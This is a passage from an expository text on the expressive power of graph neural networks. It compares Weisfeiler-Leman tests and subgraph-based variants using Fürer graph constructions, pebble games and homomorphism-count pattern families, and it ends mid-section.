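The gap between SSWL and SLFWL(2) is a little surprising, because when $w$ runs over all nodes, the test with separate multisets on triples has the same power as the test with joint entries on pairs. SSWL and SLFWL(2) both take time proportional to $nm$, but the joint entries make SLFWL(2) strictly stronger. So even the strongest subgraph network in this classification is less powerful than a test with the same running time can be. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any test with that running time is stronger than SLFWL(2).

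The remaining gap to 2-FWL comes from the intermediate nodes adjacent to neither $u$ nor $v$. In the example graph, the set $S$ of SLFWL(2) has about ten nodes for a typical pair, while 2-FWL uses all 10,000. *Chaining 2-FWL GNNs for Combinatorial Graph Alignment* (2025) keeps all 10,000 but simplifies the network. Each layer transforms only one leg's vector, then multiplies it entry by entry with the other leg's. The network needs up to twice as many layers to match 2-FWL, and each layer still takes time proportional to $n^3$.

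### Why node marking fails on the rook's graph

Mark one node in the rook's graph or the Shrikhande graph. In either graph, 1-WL ends with three groups:

| Group | Nodes | Neighbours of each node |
|---|---|---|
| marked | 1 | six near |
| near | 6 | the marked node, two near, three far |
| far | 9 | two near, four far |

The table depends only on the parameters (16,6,2,2), so every marked copy of one graph looks the same as every marked copy of the other. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* proves the corresponding result for node deletion and for marked ego-nets that cover the whole graph. Both methods separate two strongly regular graphs exactly when their parameters differ.

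3-WL is at least as strong as all these tests, even those that exchange information between the copies. In the 2-FWL update of $(u,v)$, the entries whose second leg is an edge contain the colours of $(u,w)$ for the neighbours $w$ of $v$, and those whose first leg is an edge contain the colours of $(w,v)$ for the neighbours $w$ of $u$. So 2-FWL uses all the information that SSWL uses.

Frasca and colleagues proved the 3-WL bound differently, by showing that a known network on triples, as powerful as 3-WL, can carry out every node-based subgraph method known at the time. The network takes an $n\times n\times n$ array as input, and the adjacency matrices of the $n$ copies form such an array.

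The bound no longer holds when a stronger test runs inside each copy. 3-WL separates the depth-one ego-nets of the rook's graph from those of the Shrikhande graph, although it cannot distinguish the whole graphs. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* proves that a version of DS-GNN with 3-WL inside each ego-net is strictly stronger than 3-WL.

### Deleting edges instead

Edge deletion is also not bounded by 3-WL, even when only plain 1-WL is run on each edge-deleted copy. Deleting an edge $uv$ from either graph leaves $u$ and $v$ with degree five and the other fourteen nodes with degree six. The second round of 1-WL divides those fourteen into two nodes adjacent to both $u$ and $v$, six adjacent to exactly one of them and six adjacent to neither.

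These counts are the same in both graphs, but the two common neighbours of the adjacent nodes $u$ and $v$ are themselves adjacent only in the rook's graph, where all four nodes lie in the same row or column. In the Shrikhande graph, the neighbours of $u$ form a hexagon, with these two nodes on either side of $v$. The third round therefore separates the graphs.

Deleting an edge singles out two nodes, so each colour in a copy depends on three nodes, the two ends of the edge and the node that carries the colour. The folklore test on triples can simulate this, so 4-WL is at least as strong as edge deletion. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* calls edge deletion strictly stronger than 3-WL at separating strongly regular graphs. This does not show that edge deletion separates all other graphs that 3-WL separates.

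The extra computation is modest on sparse graphs. With $m$ copies of $n$ nodes, the test stores $nm$ colours and takes $2m^2$ look-ups per round. For the graph with 10,000 nodes, it stores 200 million colours and takes 800 million look-ups per round, twice as many of each as node marking needs. Zhang and colleagues suggested developing a hierarchy for tests on edges and nodes like the one for node marking. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) still describes the power of such networks as under-explored.

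### Marking only some nodes

Another way to reduce computation is to make fewer copies. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* draws a random sample of copies in each round of training. The network then needs less memory, but it can give different outputs for two numberings of the same graph.

*Balancing Efficiency and Expressiveness* (2025) instead marks the $k$ most central nodes, as measured by walks. This choice depends on the numbering only when there are ties, and it needs $k$ copies instead of $n$. However, marking the most central nodes may add little, because 1-WL may already distinguish them. When a hub is added to both the 8-cycle and the two 4-cycles, the hub is the most central node in each graph, and 1-WL already gives it its own colour because of its degree. The test therefore fails with $k=1$, although marking an ordinary node would separate the graphs. The paper proves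 that for every fixed $k$, the test fails in the same way on some pair of graphs built with more hubs.

The same paper considers giving an ordinary message-passing network each node's centrality as a feature, which needs no copies. This method and marking the single most central node each separate a pair of graphs that the other cannot. Only marking separates two graphs in which every node has four neighbours and all nodes look alike, so centrality cannot distinguish the nodes within either graph.

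### Colouring the edges through line graphs

The line graph of $G$ has a node for every edge of $G$, and two of these nodes are neighbours if the edges share an end. Whitney proved that two connected graphs with isomorphic line graphs are isomorphic, unless one is a triangle and the other is a star with three leaves, which both have a triangle as their line graph.

Yang and Huang (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Line Graph Transformation on Graph Learning*, suggested using line graphs to avoid strongly regular graphs. They proved that taking the line graph at most twice turns any connected graph, except a cycle of length three, four or five, into one that is not strongly regular. The transformation removes the usual reason 3-WL fails, but the result does not prove that 3-WL succeeds on the new graphs.

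Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, determined how strong the WL tests are on line graphs. For connected graphs other than the triangle and the three-leaf star, 1-WL and 2-WL on the line graph are both strictly weaker than 1-WL on the original graph. Part of the reason is that an edge's degree in the line graph is $d_u+d_v-2$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of its ends, so it determines only the sum of those two degrees.

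The result reverses for 3-WL, which on the same class of graphs is strictly stronger on the line graph than on the original. Like 2-FWL, 3-WL can run on pairs of nodes, which in the line graph are pairs of edges of the original graph. Take two edges $e$ and $f$ with no common end. An edge that touches both must join an end of $e$ to an end of $f$, so there are at most four such edges, and all four exist exactly when the ends form a 4-clique. The first round of 3-WL counts these edges, which are the common neighbours of $e$ and $f$ in the line graph. Each 4-clique contains six ordered pairs of disjoint edges, so the rook's graph, which has eight 4-cliques, has $8\times 6=48$ pairs with four common neighbours, and the Shrikhande graph has none.

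The harder part is showing that the test separates every pair of graphs that 3-WL separates. Yang reconstructs the colours of node pairs in the original graph from those of edge pairs, starting with the degrees of each edge's endpoints and then working outwards by distance. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The theorem's restriction is necessary, because 3-WL on the line graph cannot separate the triangle from the three-leaf star, although they have different numbers of nodes.

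This test is therefore above 3-WL. It separates all 105 pairs of 25-node strongly regular graphs. It is incomparable with 4-WL. Two graphs built from Steiner triple systems (collections of triples in which every two points occur together exactly once) are separated by 4-WL but not by the line-graph test. Yang also gives a pair that the line-graph test separates and 4-WL does not. The line-graph test stores $m^2$ colours and takes about $2m^3$ look-ups per round. On the graph with 20,000 edges, that is about 4.4 hours per round, eight times as long as 2-FWL.

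In *LGAN*, Du, Bai and colleagues (2025) also describe their network as a local imitation of 2-FWL, but it needs much less computation. It forms the line graph of each node's ego-net and sums over the line graph's nodes in two groups, the edges at the central node and the edges among its neighbours. They prove that the network is stronger than 2-WL, which in their numbering means stronger than 1-WL. But each layer keeps only one vector per node, and the two groups contain the same information as the NC-1-WL update. If the network also keeps the node's own vector, as one version does, and its functions map different multisets to different results, it has exactly the power of NC-1-WL and so also fails to distinguish the 8-cycle from the two 4-cycles.

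## How are tests separated when no small example is known?

The small pairs in the earlier tables cannot separate the tests between plain node marking and 2-FWL. Random graphs don't help, because 1-WL identifies almost all of them. Cai, Fürer and Immerman faced the same difficulty in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* (1992), when nobody knew whether 4-WL might identify every graph. They constructed each pair from a smaller base graph, so that the two graphs differ only by a twist, which can be placed on any edge of the base. Zhang and colleagues use a more compact version that Fürer published in 2001, which also produces two of the pairs from earlier sections.

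### Copies and a twist

Start with a connected base graph. Replace each node $x$ by several copies $(x,S)$, one for every set $S$ of neighbours of $x$ that has an even number of members. A node with $d$ neighbours gets $2^{d-1}$ copies, which form its group. Two copies from the same group are never adjacent. If $x$ and $y$ are adjacent in the base graph, join $(x,S)$ to $(y,T)$ when

$$y\in S \iff x\in T,$$

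that is, when both statements are true or both are false. For the second graph, pick one edge $xy$ of the base and reverse the rule there, so that $(x,S)$ and $(y,T)$ are adjacent when exactly one of the statements is true. That edge is now twisted, and the two graphs form a Fürer pair.

If the base is a triangle with nodes 1, 2 and 3, each node has two neighbours and therefore two copies, one for the empty set and one for the set of both neighbours. For node 1 these are written $1$ and $1'$ respectively, and likewise for 2 and 3. The rule joins plain copies to plain copies and primed to primed, which gives the two triangles $1,2,3$ and $1',2',3'$. Twisting the edge between 1 and 2 joins $1$ to $2'$ and $1'$ to $2$ instead, which gives the single hexagon $1,2',3',1',2,3$. Chen, Flum and Liu (2025), in *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs*, picture the two triangles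 on opposite faces of a closed strip of paper. The twist turns the strip into a Möbius strip, which has only one face, so the triangles become one cycle.

Twisting a different edge gives an isomorphic graph. Suppose $xy$ is twisted and $z$ is another neighbour of $y$. We can rename every copy $(y,S)$ by switching whether $x$ and $z$ each belong to $S$. The sets stay even, and the renaming reverses the rule only on $xy$ and $yz$, so the twist moves from $xy$ to $yz$. Repeating this step can move the twist to any edge of the base graph, and two twists on the same edge cancel.

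A parity argument shows that the twist cannot disappear. If we choose one copy $(x,S_x)$ from each group so that the copies of adjacent base nodes are always adjacent, and add up the sizes of the chosen sets, each untwisted edge contributes 0 or 2 to the total and each twisted edge contributes 1. With one twist the total is odd, but every set has even size, so no such choice exists. Without a twist, each choice corresponds to a set of base edges with an even number at every node. A connected base graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has $2^{m-n+1}$ of these sets. When the base graph is a triangle, there are two choices, which are the two triangles in the untwisted graph.

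### The rook's graph from $K_4$

The complete graph $K_4$ gives a harder pair. Each of its four nodes has three neighbours, so it has four copies, one for the empty set and one for each pair of neighbours. Both graphs therefore have 16 nodes. Each copy is adjacent to two of the four copies in each of the three other groups, so it has six neighbours.

To count common neighbours, first take copies of two different base nodes $x$ and $y$. Any common neighbour is a copy $(z,U)$ of one of the other two base nodes. The edge rules determine whether $x$ and $y$ belong to $U$, and because $U$ is even, this also determines whether the fourth base node does. So exactly one copy of each of the other two base nodes is a common neighbour, whether or not the copies of $x$ and $y$ are adjacent. A twist only changes which copy it is.

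For two copies $(x,S)$ and $(x,S')$ of the same node, $S$ and $S'$ differ on exactly two of the three neighbours of $x$. A copy of a neighbour $y$ can be adjacent to both only if $S$ and $S'$ agree on $y$. This is true of only one neighbour, and two of its copies are adjacent to both. So any two nodes of either graph have exactly two common neighbours.

Both graphs are therefore strongly regular with parameters (16,6,2,2), and by Shrikhande's theorem each is either the rook's graph or the Shrikhande graph. A 4-clique contains one copy from each group, so the parity argument directly gives the number of 4-cliques. The untwisted graph has $2^{6-4+1}=8$ of them, so it is the rook's graph, while the twisted graph has none, so it is the Shrikhande graph.

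### Keeping the groups apart

For $K_4$, the clique count alone proves that the graphs differ. In general, the parity argument excludes only isomorphisms that send each group to a group. An isomorphism might instead spread the copies of one base node over several groups, as some symmetries of the rook's graph do. *All polyhedral graphs with at most 16 vertices are Schurian* reports 1,152 symmetries for the rook's graph and 192 for the Shrikhande graph. In either graph, the 24 permutations of the base nodes and 8 renamings of the copies account for $24\times 8=192$ symmetries, so five in six symmetries of the rook's graph break up the groups.

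Cai and colleagues prevented this by giving the groups different colours. Zhang and colleagues number the base nodes and attach a chain of $i+1$ new nodes to all copies of node $i$. The chains all have different lengths, so any isomorphism must map copies of node $i$ to copies of node $i$.

Chains add roughly $n^2/2$ nodes for a base graph with $n$ nodes. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing colours with extra pieces of graph weakens results about how the required WL level grows with graph size. They prove that the original 1992 graphs work without colours or additions. Those graphs contain extra connecting nodes, so the version for $K_4$ has 40 nodes instead of 16, but every node has only three neighbours.

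### The pebble game

Running a test on a Fürer pair shows whether the test separates that pair, but gives little idea of how to design the next pair. Cai and colleagues used a game for this. One player, Spoiler, tries to expose a difference between two graphs, and the other, Duplicator, tries to hide it. The game for 2-FWL uses three pairs of pebbles, with one pebble in each pair for each graph.

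A move has three steps:

1. Spoiler picks up a pair of pebbles.
2. Duplicator announces a one-to-one matching $f$ between the nodes of the two graphs.
3. Spoiler puts one pebble on any node $w$ of the first graph and its partner on $f(w)$ in the second.

Spoiler wins if two pebbled nodes are equal or adjacent in one graph and the corresponding nodes in the other are not. Duplicator wins if this never happens. *Logarithmic Weisfeiler--Leman and Treewidth* (2023) credits this version to Hella. In the 1992 version, Spoiler names a set of nodes and Duplicator answers with a set of the same size, which has the same effect. With two pairs of pebbles, the game describes 1-WL.

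Duplicator survives the game with two pairs of pebbles on the two triangles and the hexagon. When Spoiler picks up a pair, at most one pair remains, on nodes $a$ and $a'$. Both nodes have two neighbours and three non-neighbours, so Duplicator matches $a$ with $a'$, neighbours with neighbours and non-neighbours with non-neighbours. Wherever Spoiler then places the pair, the pebbled nodes are related in the same way in both graphs, and Duplicator can repeat the strategy on the next move.

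With three pairs, Spoiler wins in three moves. Spoiler places the first pair on any node $a$ of a triangle and its partner $a'$. The second goes on a neighbour $b$ of $a$ and its partner $b'$, which must be a neighbour of $a'$ or Spoiler has already won. The third goes on the remaining corner of the triangle, which is adjacent to both $a$ and $b$, and its partner. No node of the hexagon is adjacent to both $a'$ and $b'$, so Duplicator loses whichever node it matched with that corner.

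The game agrees with 2-FWL because its moves follow the update rule. Suppose pebbles lie on $(u,v)$ and $(u',v')$, and these pairs first receive different colours in round $t+1$. Their multisets of two-part entries then differ, so any matching sends some $w$ to a $w'$ with a different entry. Either $(u,w)$ and $(u',w')$ or $(w,v)$ and $(w',v')$ already had different colours after round $t$. Spoiler puts the third pair of pebbles on $w$ and $w'$, keeps the pebbles on the two node pairs whose colours differ, and lifts the remaining pair of pebbles. Repeating this leads back to node pairs with different starting colours, so Spoiler wins. If the colours never differ, Duplicator can always match nodes with equal entries.

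### Rules for the weaker tests

Zhang and colleagues give each test on pairs of nodes its own version of the game. Two pebbles stay on each graph between moves, $u$ on the marked node and $v$ on the node that carries the colour. The tests differ in how Spoiler may move them:

| Test | Spoiler's options in one move |
|---|---|
| SWL | move $v$ to a neighbour of its node |
| PSWL | the same, or move $u$ onto the node of $v$ |
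| GSWL | move $v$ to a neighbour of its node, or $u$ to any node |
| SSWL | move either pebble to a neighbour of its node |
| LFWL(2) | name $v$'s node or one of its neighbours, then move either pebble there |
| SLFWL(2) | name either pebble's node or a neighbour of either, then move either pebble there |
| 2-FWL | name any node, then move either pebble there |

With VS pooling, which combines the colours within each marked copy first, the players place $u$ and then $v$, while with SV pooling they place $v$ first. In the games for the last three tests, the players start by placing both pebbles at the same time. Zhang and colleagues prove that each test separates two graphs exactly when Spoiler can win its game on them.

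In the last three tests, Spoiler can also see Duplicator's answer before choosing which pebble to move. In SSWL, Spoiler must choose first, because the update collects the colours of the two legs in separate multisets, and a difference has to appear in one of them. In SLFWL(2), each entry holds the colours of both legs, so Duplicator's answer has to be right for both at once, and Spoiler can choose after seeing it.

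### Fencing in the twist

On Fürer pairs with chains, the players can ignore the copies and play on the base graph. Duplicator must answer a pebble on a copy of $x$ with a pebble on a copy of $x$, because otherwise Spoiler can follow the chain to its end and win. The pebbles fix the copies they lie on, but renaming other copies can still move the twist along any route that avoids pebbled base nodes.

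Pebbled nodes therefore divide the edges of the base graph into regions. Two edges are in the same region if a path connects them without passing through a pebbled node. The game depends only on which region holds the twist. When a new pebble splits that region, Duplicator chooses which piece keeps the twist. When Spoiler lifts a pebble, the regions that met there may merge. Spoiler wins once the twist is on a single edge between two pebbled nodes, since the pebbled copies are then adjacent in only one of the graphs.

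The game has two more rules. Duplicator may spread an odd number of twists over several regions, because twists cancel in pairs. When a marked-node test moves a pebble to a neighbour, Duplicator must also answer with a neighbour, so the twist cannot stay on the edge the pebble has just crossed. Zhang and colleagues prove that this game has the same winner as the full one if every base node has at least two neighbours and some node has at least three.

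The triangle is too small for that theorem, but it shows the idea. Pebbles on two corners leave the twist on the two-edge route through the third corner. A third pebble on that corner splits the route into single edges, and Spoiler wins. With only two pebbles, Spoiler must lift one before placing another, which merges the regions that the two pebbles had separated.

Spoiler cannot win on $K_4$ even with three pebbles. When three nodes are pebbled, Duplicator keeps the twist on the three edges at the fourth node. Spoiler has to lift a pebble to reach that node, and Duplicator then moves the twist to the three edges at the node just freed. This is another proof that 2-FWL cannot separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

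*Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* (2023) relates the game to one in which cops try to corner a robber on the base graph, with the pebbles as the cops and the twist as the robber. *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* (2024) reports that Spoiler wins with $k+1$ pairs of pebbles exactly when the base has treewidth at most $k$. So 2-FWL separates a Fürer pair exactly when the base has treewidth at most 2. If the treewidth is 1, 1-WL already separates the pair. A base graph meant to separate two tests between 1-WL and 2-FWL must therefore have treewidth exactly 2.

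### Walking, jumping and waiting

A ladder, two long rows of nodes joined by rungs, is the simplest base graph on which the rules for moving pebbles matter. Pebbles on both ends of a rung separate the ladder into two sides, and the twist is on one of them, say the right. In the game for 2-FWL, Spoiler places the third pebble one step to the right in the top row and removes the old top pebble, then does the same in the bottom row. Repeating these moves keeps the sides separated throughout and shrinks the one with the twist until Spoiler wins at the end of the ladder.

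This takes many moves because three pebbles are not enough for two walls, so Spoiler cannot keep halving the ladder. *Walk refinement, walk logic, and the iteration number of the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm* (2019) explains that Duplicator can limit the loss per round to a constant. The number of rounds that 2-FWL needs on these graphs therefore grows in proportion to their size.

In SSWL, Spoiler can also push the wall forward, because either pebble can walk one step to the right and Duplicator cannot leave the twist on the edge it crosses. In GSWL, only $v$ walks, while $u$ jumps. When $u$ jumps to the next node, Duplicator does not have to answer with a neighbour, so the twist can stay on the edge between the old and new positions of $u$. When Spoiler then lifts the old pebble, that edge joins the region behind the wall, and the twist escapes to the left. Zhang and colleagues use this to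 prove that GSWL is strictly weaker than SSWL, although jumping seems more powerful than walking.

The order of the first two pebbles matters for SWL because $u$ never moves once placed. Zhang and colleagues use a base graph with two equal halves that meet at one node. With SV pooling, Spoiler puts $v$ on that node, sees which half Duplicator chooses for the twist, and then places $u$ inside that half. With VS pooling, Spoiler has to place $u$ before learning which half has the twist, and cannot win.

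### SSWL is strictly weaker than SLFWL(2)

SLFWL(2) is at least as strong as SSWL, so proving it strictly stronger requires only a pair of graphs that SLFWL(2) separates and SSWL does not. The following construction uses the same moves as Zhang and colleagues' proof. The base graph is a triangle $p,q,r$ with another triangle on each side. Node $x$ is adjacent to $p$ and $q$, node $y$ to $q$ and $r$, and node $z$ to $r$ and $p$. The graph has six nodes and nine edges, and each edge belongs to exactly one of the three outer triangles $pqx$, $qry$ and $rpz$.

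Pebbles on $p$ and $q$ divide the edges into three regions: the edge $pq$, the path through $x$, and the other six edges. The largest region leaves out only the triangle $pqx$, and pebbles on any other two inner corners work the same way. Any other placement of two pebbles leaves out at most one edge. The largest region therefore always contains at least six of the nine edges.

In the game for SSWL, Duplicator can keep the twist in the largest region forever. Suppose Spoiler moves one pebble from $b$ to a neighbour $b'$. The largest regions before and after the move each contain at least six of the nine edges, so they share at least three edges. At least two of these are not the crossed edge $bb'$, and Duplicator leaves the twist on one of them. After Spoiler lifts the pebble from $b$, the twist is in the new largest region. That region is never a single edge, so Spoiler never wins, and SSWL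 cannot separate the pair.

In the game for SLFWL(2), Spoiler starts with pebbles on $p$ and $q$. Duplicator has to put the twist in the six-edge region, since the edge $pq$ loses immediately and the route through $x$ loses once Spoiler names $x$. Spoiler then names $r$, which is adjacent to both pebbles, and waits. The region splits into four pieces:

| Duplicator's choice for the twist | Pebbles Spoiler keeps | What follows |
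|---|---|---|
| edge $pr$ | $p$ and $r$ | Spoiler wins |
| edge $qr$ | $q$ and $r$ | Spoiler wins |
| route through $z$ | $p$ and $r$ | the route is fenced in; Spoiler names $z$ and wins |
| route through $y$ | $q$ and $r$ | the route is fenced in; Spoiler names $y$ and wins |

Spreading three twists over three of the pieces fails too, because at least one of them would be on $pr$ or $qr$.

Duplicator survives only if some edge lies in the largest region for all three pairs of corners. No edge does, because those regions leave out the three outer triangles, which together cover every edge. In SSWL, Duplicator only needs an edge that works for the one pebble Spoiler has announced. For example, if Spoiler is going to move the pebble on $q$ to $r$, the route through $y$ is safe because it joins the rest of the graph when Spoiler lifts that pebble.

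SLFWL(2) therefore separates the pair, but SSWL does not. Every node that Spoiler names after the start is adjacent to both pebbles, so the same moves are legal in LFWL(2), and it separates the pair too. SSWL is therefore not at least as strong as LFWL(2).

### The remaining gap to 2-FWL

A small change to the base graph gives a pair that 2-FWL separates and SLFWL(2) does not. The changed base graph has nine nodes and twelve edges. Three of the nodes are hubs, and each pair of hubs is connected by two separate paths with one node in the middle of each. Pebbles on two hubs cut off the four edges between them, and the three pairs of hubs together contain all twelve edges.

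With two hubs pebbled, Spoiler wants to name the third, which 2-FWL allows. The twist must then be on one of the routes to the third hub, so Spoiler keeps the pebbles at both ends of that route and names its middle node.

In SLFWL(2), Spoiler can name only a pebbled node or a neighbour of one. No two hubs are adjacent, so the two pebbled nodes and the named node never include all three hubs. Each choice of which two of these three nodes keep their pebbles gives a largest region, and at least seven of the twelve edges lie in all of these regions. Duplicator can therefore always put the twist on an edge that will be in the largest region whichever pebble moves.

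### How large and how typical the pairs are

The base graph with the three outer triangles has six nodes, but its inner corners have four neighbours each, so each has eight copies in the Fürer graphs. These graphs have 30 nodes without chains and 57 with them. The Fürer graphs for the base graph with three hubs have 36 nodes without chains and 90 with them. Smaller pairs may well separate the same tests. The game helps to find a pair that works, but proving that no smaller pair exists would mean covering every smaller graph.

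Some separations need fewer nodes. Zhang and colleagues compare plain node marking with tests that use shortest-path or resistance distances on Fürer graphs with 20 and 26 nodes. SWL(VS) separates the 20-node pair, but the distance tests do not. The distance tests separate the 26-node pair, but SWL(VS) and even the stronger SWL(SV) do not. Zhang and colleagues have no game for the distance tests, so they ran those tests on the graphs and left explaining the results to future work.

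None of these pairs looks much like a molecule. In the 57-node graphs, a copy of an inner corner has eleven neighbours and a copy of an outer node has nine. The pairs also depend on the copies within a group looking alike. Labels that singled out one copy in each group would have the same effect as a pebble on every base node, and 1-WL would separate the graphs in its first round. Real data often has node labels, but they may not single out copies in this way.

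The proofs of strictness do not establish how often a dataset contains two graphs that SLFWL(2) separates and SSWL does not. Small Fürer pairs can be ordinary graphs, such as the hexagon and the two triangles, but the pairs that separate the stronger tests come from base graphs designed for the purpose. Cai and colleagues remark that hard cases for graph isomorphism are difficult to construct in general. They did not know whether their own graphs would slow down nauty, which was reputed to be the fastest practical isomorphism program at the time. Nauty refines colours but also makes heavy use of symmetries.

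## Can the power of each test be described exactly?

The Fürer pairs prove that SLFWL(2) is strictly stronger than SSWL, but they don't show how much more it detects. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* describes the difference by listing, for each test, every pattern whose homomorphism count the test determines, so two tests can be compared by comparing their lists.

### A family of patterns for each test

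The list must meet two conditions to count as the test's pattern family. First, the test fails to separate two graphs exactly when every pattern in the list has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Second, the list is maximal, meaning that for every pattern outside it, the test fails to separate some pair of graphs with different homomorphism counts for that pattern.

By Lovász's theorem, the family of a test that separates all non-isomorphic graphs contains every graph. By the treewidth theorem, the family for 1-WL is the forests, and the family for 2-FWL is the graphs of treewidth at most 2. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* identifies the families for three tests in between: plain node marking (SWL(VS)), which it calls Subgraph GNN; SSWL, which it calls Local 2-GNN; and SLFWL(2), which it calls Local 2-FGNN.

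Only connected patterns matter, because the count of a disconnected pattern is the product of the counts of its parts. The published descriptions also have to be read as covering only connected patterns. For example, the paper describes node marking by the patterns that become a forest when one node is deleted. Taken literally, this description excludes two separate triangles, even though their count is the square of the triangle count.

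Node marking can count these patterns because it reduces the problem to counting maps of trees. Let $r$ be a pattern node whose deletion leaves a forest, and fix the graph node $x$ to which $r$ maps. Every neighbour of $r$ in the pattern must then map to a neighbour of $x$. In the copy of the graph where $x$ is marked, 1-WL distinguishes the neighbours of $x$ from other nodes after one round, so it can count the maps of each remaining tree that meet this restriction. Multiplying these counts over the trees and summing the products over all $x$ gives the total number of maps of the pattern.

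For the diamond, let $r$ be one of the two middle nodes. The rest is a path of three nodes, all adjacent to $r$, so the count is

$$\sum_x\ \sum_{v\in N(x)} |N(v)\cap N(x)|^2 .$$

In both the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph this is $16\times 6\times 2^2=384$.

Conversely, the result of 1-WL on the copy marked at $x$ depends only on counts of trees in which certain nodes must map to $x$. Merging those nodes into one gives a pattern that becomes a forest when the merged node is removed.

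### Nested ears

The stronger tests need a different description, the nested ear decomposition, which *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* adapts from Eppstein's work on graphs of treewidth 2. This decomposition divides the edges of a pattern into paths, called ears. The first ear can be drawn as a horizontal line. Each later ear attaches to an earlier one, either as a branch with one end on it or as an arch with both ends on it, and its other nodes appear in no earlier ear. Arches on the same ear may not cross, so the stretches of the ear below any two arches either share no edge or one contains the other.

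A cycle has a nested ear decomposition in which all edges but one form the line and the last edge is an arch over it. The 4-clique has no such decomposition. If the line is $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$, the arches $ac$ and $bd$ cross. Every other attempt fails too, because a pattern has a nested ear decomposition exactly when its treewidth is at most 2, and the 4-clique has treewidth 3.

Restricting the arches gives the smaller families:

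| Test | Connected patterns in its family | A pattern that the previous test's family lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | trees: branches but no arches | |
| SWL(VS) | all arches share one end | triangle |
| SSWL | arches on the same ear all stand one over another ("strong") | two triangles joined by an edge |
| SLFWL(2) | the same, but arches over a single edge may stand anywhere ("almost strong") | a triangle with another triangle on each side |
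| 2-FWL | any nested ear decomposition | three hubs, each two linked by two paths of two edges |

The condition for SWL(VS) is equivalent to the deletion condition because deleting the shared end cuts every arch. Two triangles joined by an edge fail it, since deleting any one vertex leaves a triangle intact, but they have a strong decomposition. One triangle is a two-edge line with an arch over it, and a branch connects it to the other triangle, which closes with its own arch.

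The last two patterns in the table are the base graphs from the previous section. The first has an inner triangle $p,q,r$, and its decomposition starts from the line $p$–$q$–$r$. The outer nodes next to $pq$ and $qr$ give two arches side by side, each over a single edge. The edge $pr$ is an arch over both, and the last outer node gives an arch over $pr$. This decomposition is almost strong but not strong. In the second pattern, which has three hubs, the side-by-side arches each cover two edges, so the decomposition is not almost strong.

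The rule against neighbouring arches matches how the two pebbles of SSWL move. They start at the ends of one arch and move inwards to the ends of the next, which leaves a gap if another arch is beside it.

*Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* also counts the small patterns in each family. Of the 112 connected graphs with six nodes, the family for 1-WL contains 6, SWL(VS) 51, SSWL 55, and SLFWL(2) and 2-FWL 56 each. Most of the gain therefore comes with the first mark. The only six-node pattern that SLFWL(2) adds to SSWL is the triangle with three outer triangles, and 2-FWL adds no more. These counts show how large the gaps are, but they weight all patterns equally, which is rarely right for a given task.

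Marking two nodes at a time extends the family to every pattern that becomes a forest when two nodes are deleted. This includes the 4-clique, so the test separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. It is still not stronger than 3-WL, because the family leaves out some patterns of treewidth 2. One is a ladder of two rows with six nodes each, which has five squares, and deleting two nodes breaks at most four of them.

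### From families to strictness

If the family of test A contains the family of test B, then A is at least as strong as B. If A's family also contains a pattern $F$ that B's lacks, then, because B's family is maximal, there are two graphs with different counts of $F$ that B does not separate. A separates them because it determines that count, so A is strictly stronger.

The argument fails without maximality. Roberson (2022), in *Oddomorphisms and homomorphism indistinguishability over graphs of bounded degree*, points to Dvořák's theorem that homomorphism counts from 2-degenerate graphs determine every graph up to isomorphism. A graph is 2-degenerate if every subgraph has a node with at most two neighbours. The 4-clique is not 2-degenerate, but adding it to the family of patterns, or adding all other graphs, does not make the test stronger. Roberson calls a family homomorphism-distinguishing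 closed if it is maximal, meaning that adding any new pattern would change the test.

One can prove a family maximal by using the Fürer pair built from the missing pattern. Suppose $F$ is connected and lies outside the family. The pebble game shows that the test does not separate the pair, so we only need to show that $F$ has more homomorphisms into the untwisted graph. Roberson sorts the maps by the base node below each image. Within each group, the maps correspond to the solutions of a system of linear equations over the numbers 0 and 1, with $1+1=0$. The twist changes only the right-hand sides, which are all zero in the untwisted graph. The twisted system therefore has either as many solutions as the untwisted one or none. In the group where every node of $F$ goes to a copy of itself, the parity argument from the previous section shows that the twisted system has no solutions, so the totals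 differ. For the 4-clique there are 24 groups like this, one for each renumbering of its nodes, with eight maps each. This gives 192 homomorphisms into the rook's graph and none into the Shrikhande graph.

Any connected pattern in A's family but not in B's can serve as a base graph. For example, the triangle separates node marking from 1-WL, and using it as the base graph gives the hexagon and the two triangles.

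Roberson also showed that the other patterns with different counts in a Fürer pair are those with a "weak oddomorphism" to the base graph, a homomorphism that satisfies certain parity conditions on some part of the pattern. When the base graph is a triangle, a cycle must wrap around it an odd number of times. A 9-cycle wraps around three times and has 1,020 homomorphisms into the two triangles but none into the hexagon. A 6-cycle wraps around twice and has 132 into each.

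A family is maximal if it is closed under disjoint unions and taking connected parts, and no weak oddomorphism leads from a pattern in the family to one outside it. Roberson used this criterion to show that the forests and the graphs of treewidth at most 2 are maximal families, and Neuen used it for every larger treewidth. *Distinguishing Graphs by Counting Homomorphisms from Sparse Graphs* (2026) lists planar graphs and graphs of bounded degree among the families that the criterion covers. Roberson conjectured that a family is maximal whenever it is closed under disjoint unions, deleting nodes, and deleting and contracting edges.

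Some tests have no pattern family. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* gives an artificial example, which outputs the cycle's length if the graph is a single odd cycle and runs 1-WL otherwise. This test separates a 9-cycle from three triangles, so it is strictly stronger than 1-WL. But no Fürer pair includes a graph that is a single odd cycle, so the test determines the counts of forests only, and forest counts do not explain its extra power. The paper conjectures that every test that refines colours until they are stable has a pattern family. It leaves open what the family of GSWL is.

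### Which cycles and paths can each test count?

As with 1-WL and 3-WL, a test determines the number of copies of a pattern if all the pattern's images lie in the test's family. This condition is also necessary. Different terms in the combination of homomorphism counts might seem able to cancel, but a product of graphs rules this out. Let $G\times K$ have a node for each pair $(g,k)$, with an edge wherever both coordinates have one. Then

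$$\hom(F,G\times K)=\hom(F,G)\cdot\hom(F,K).$$

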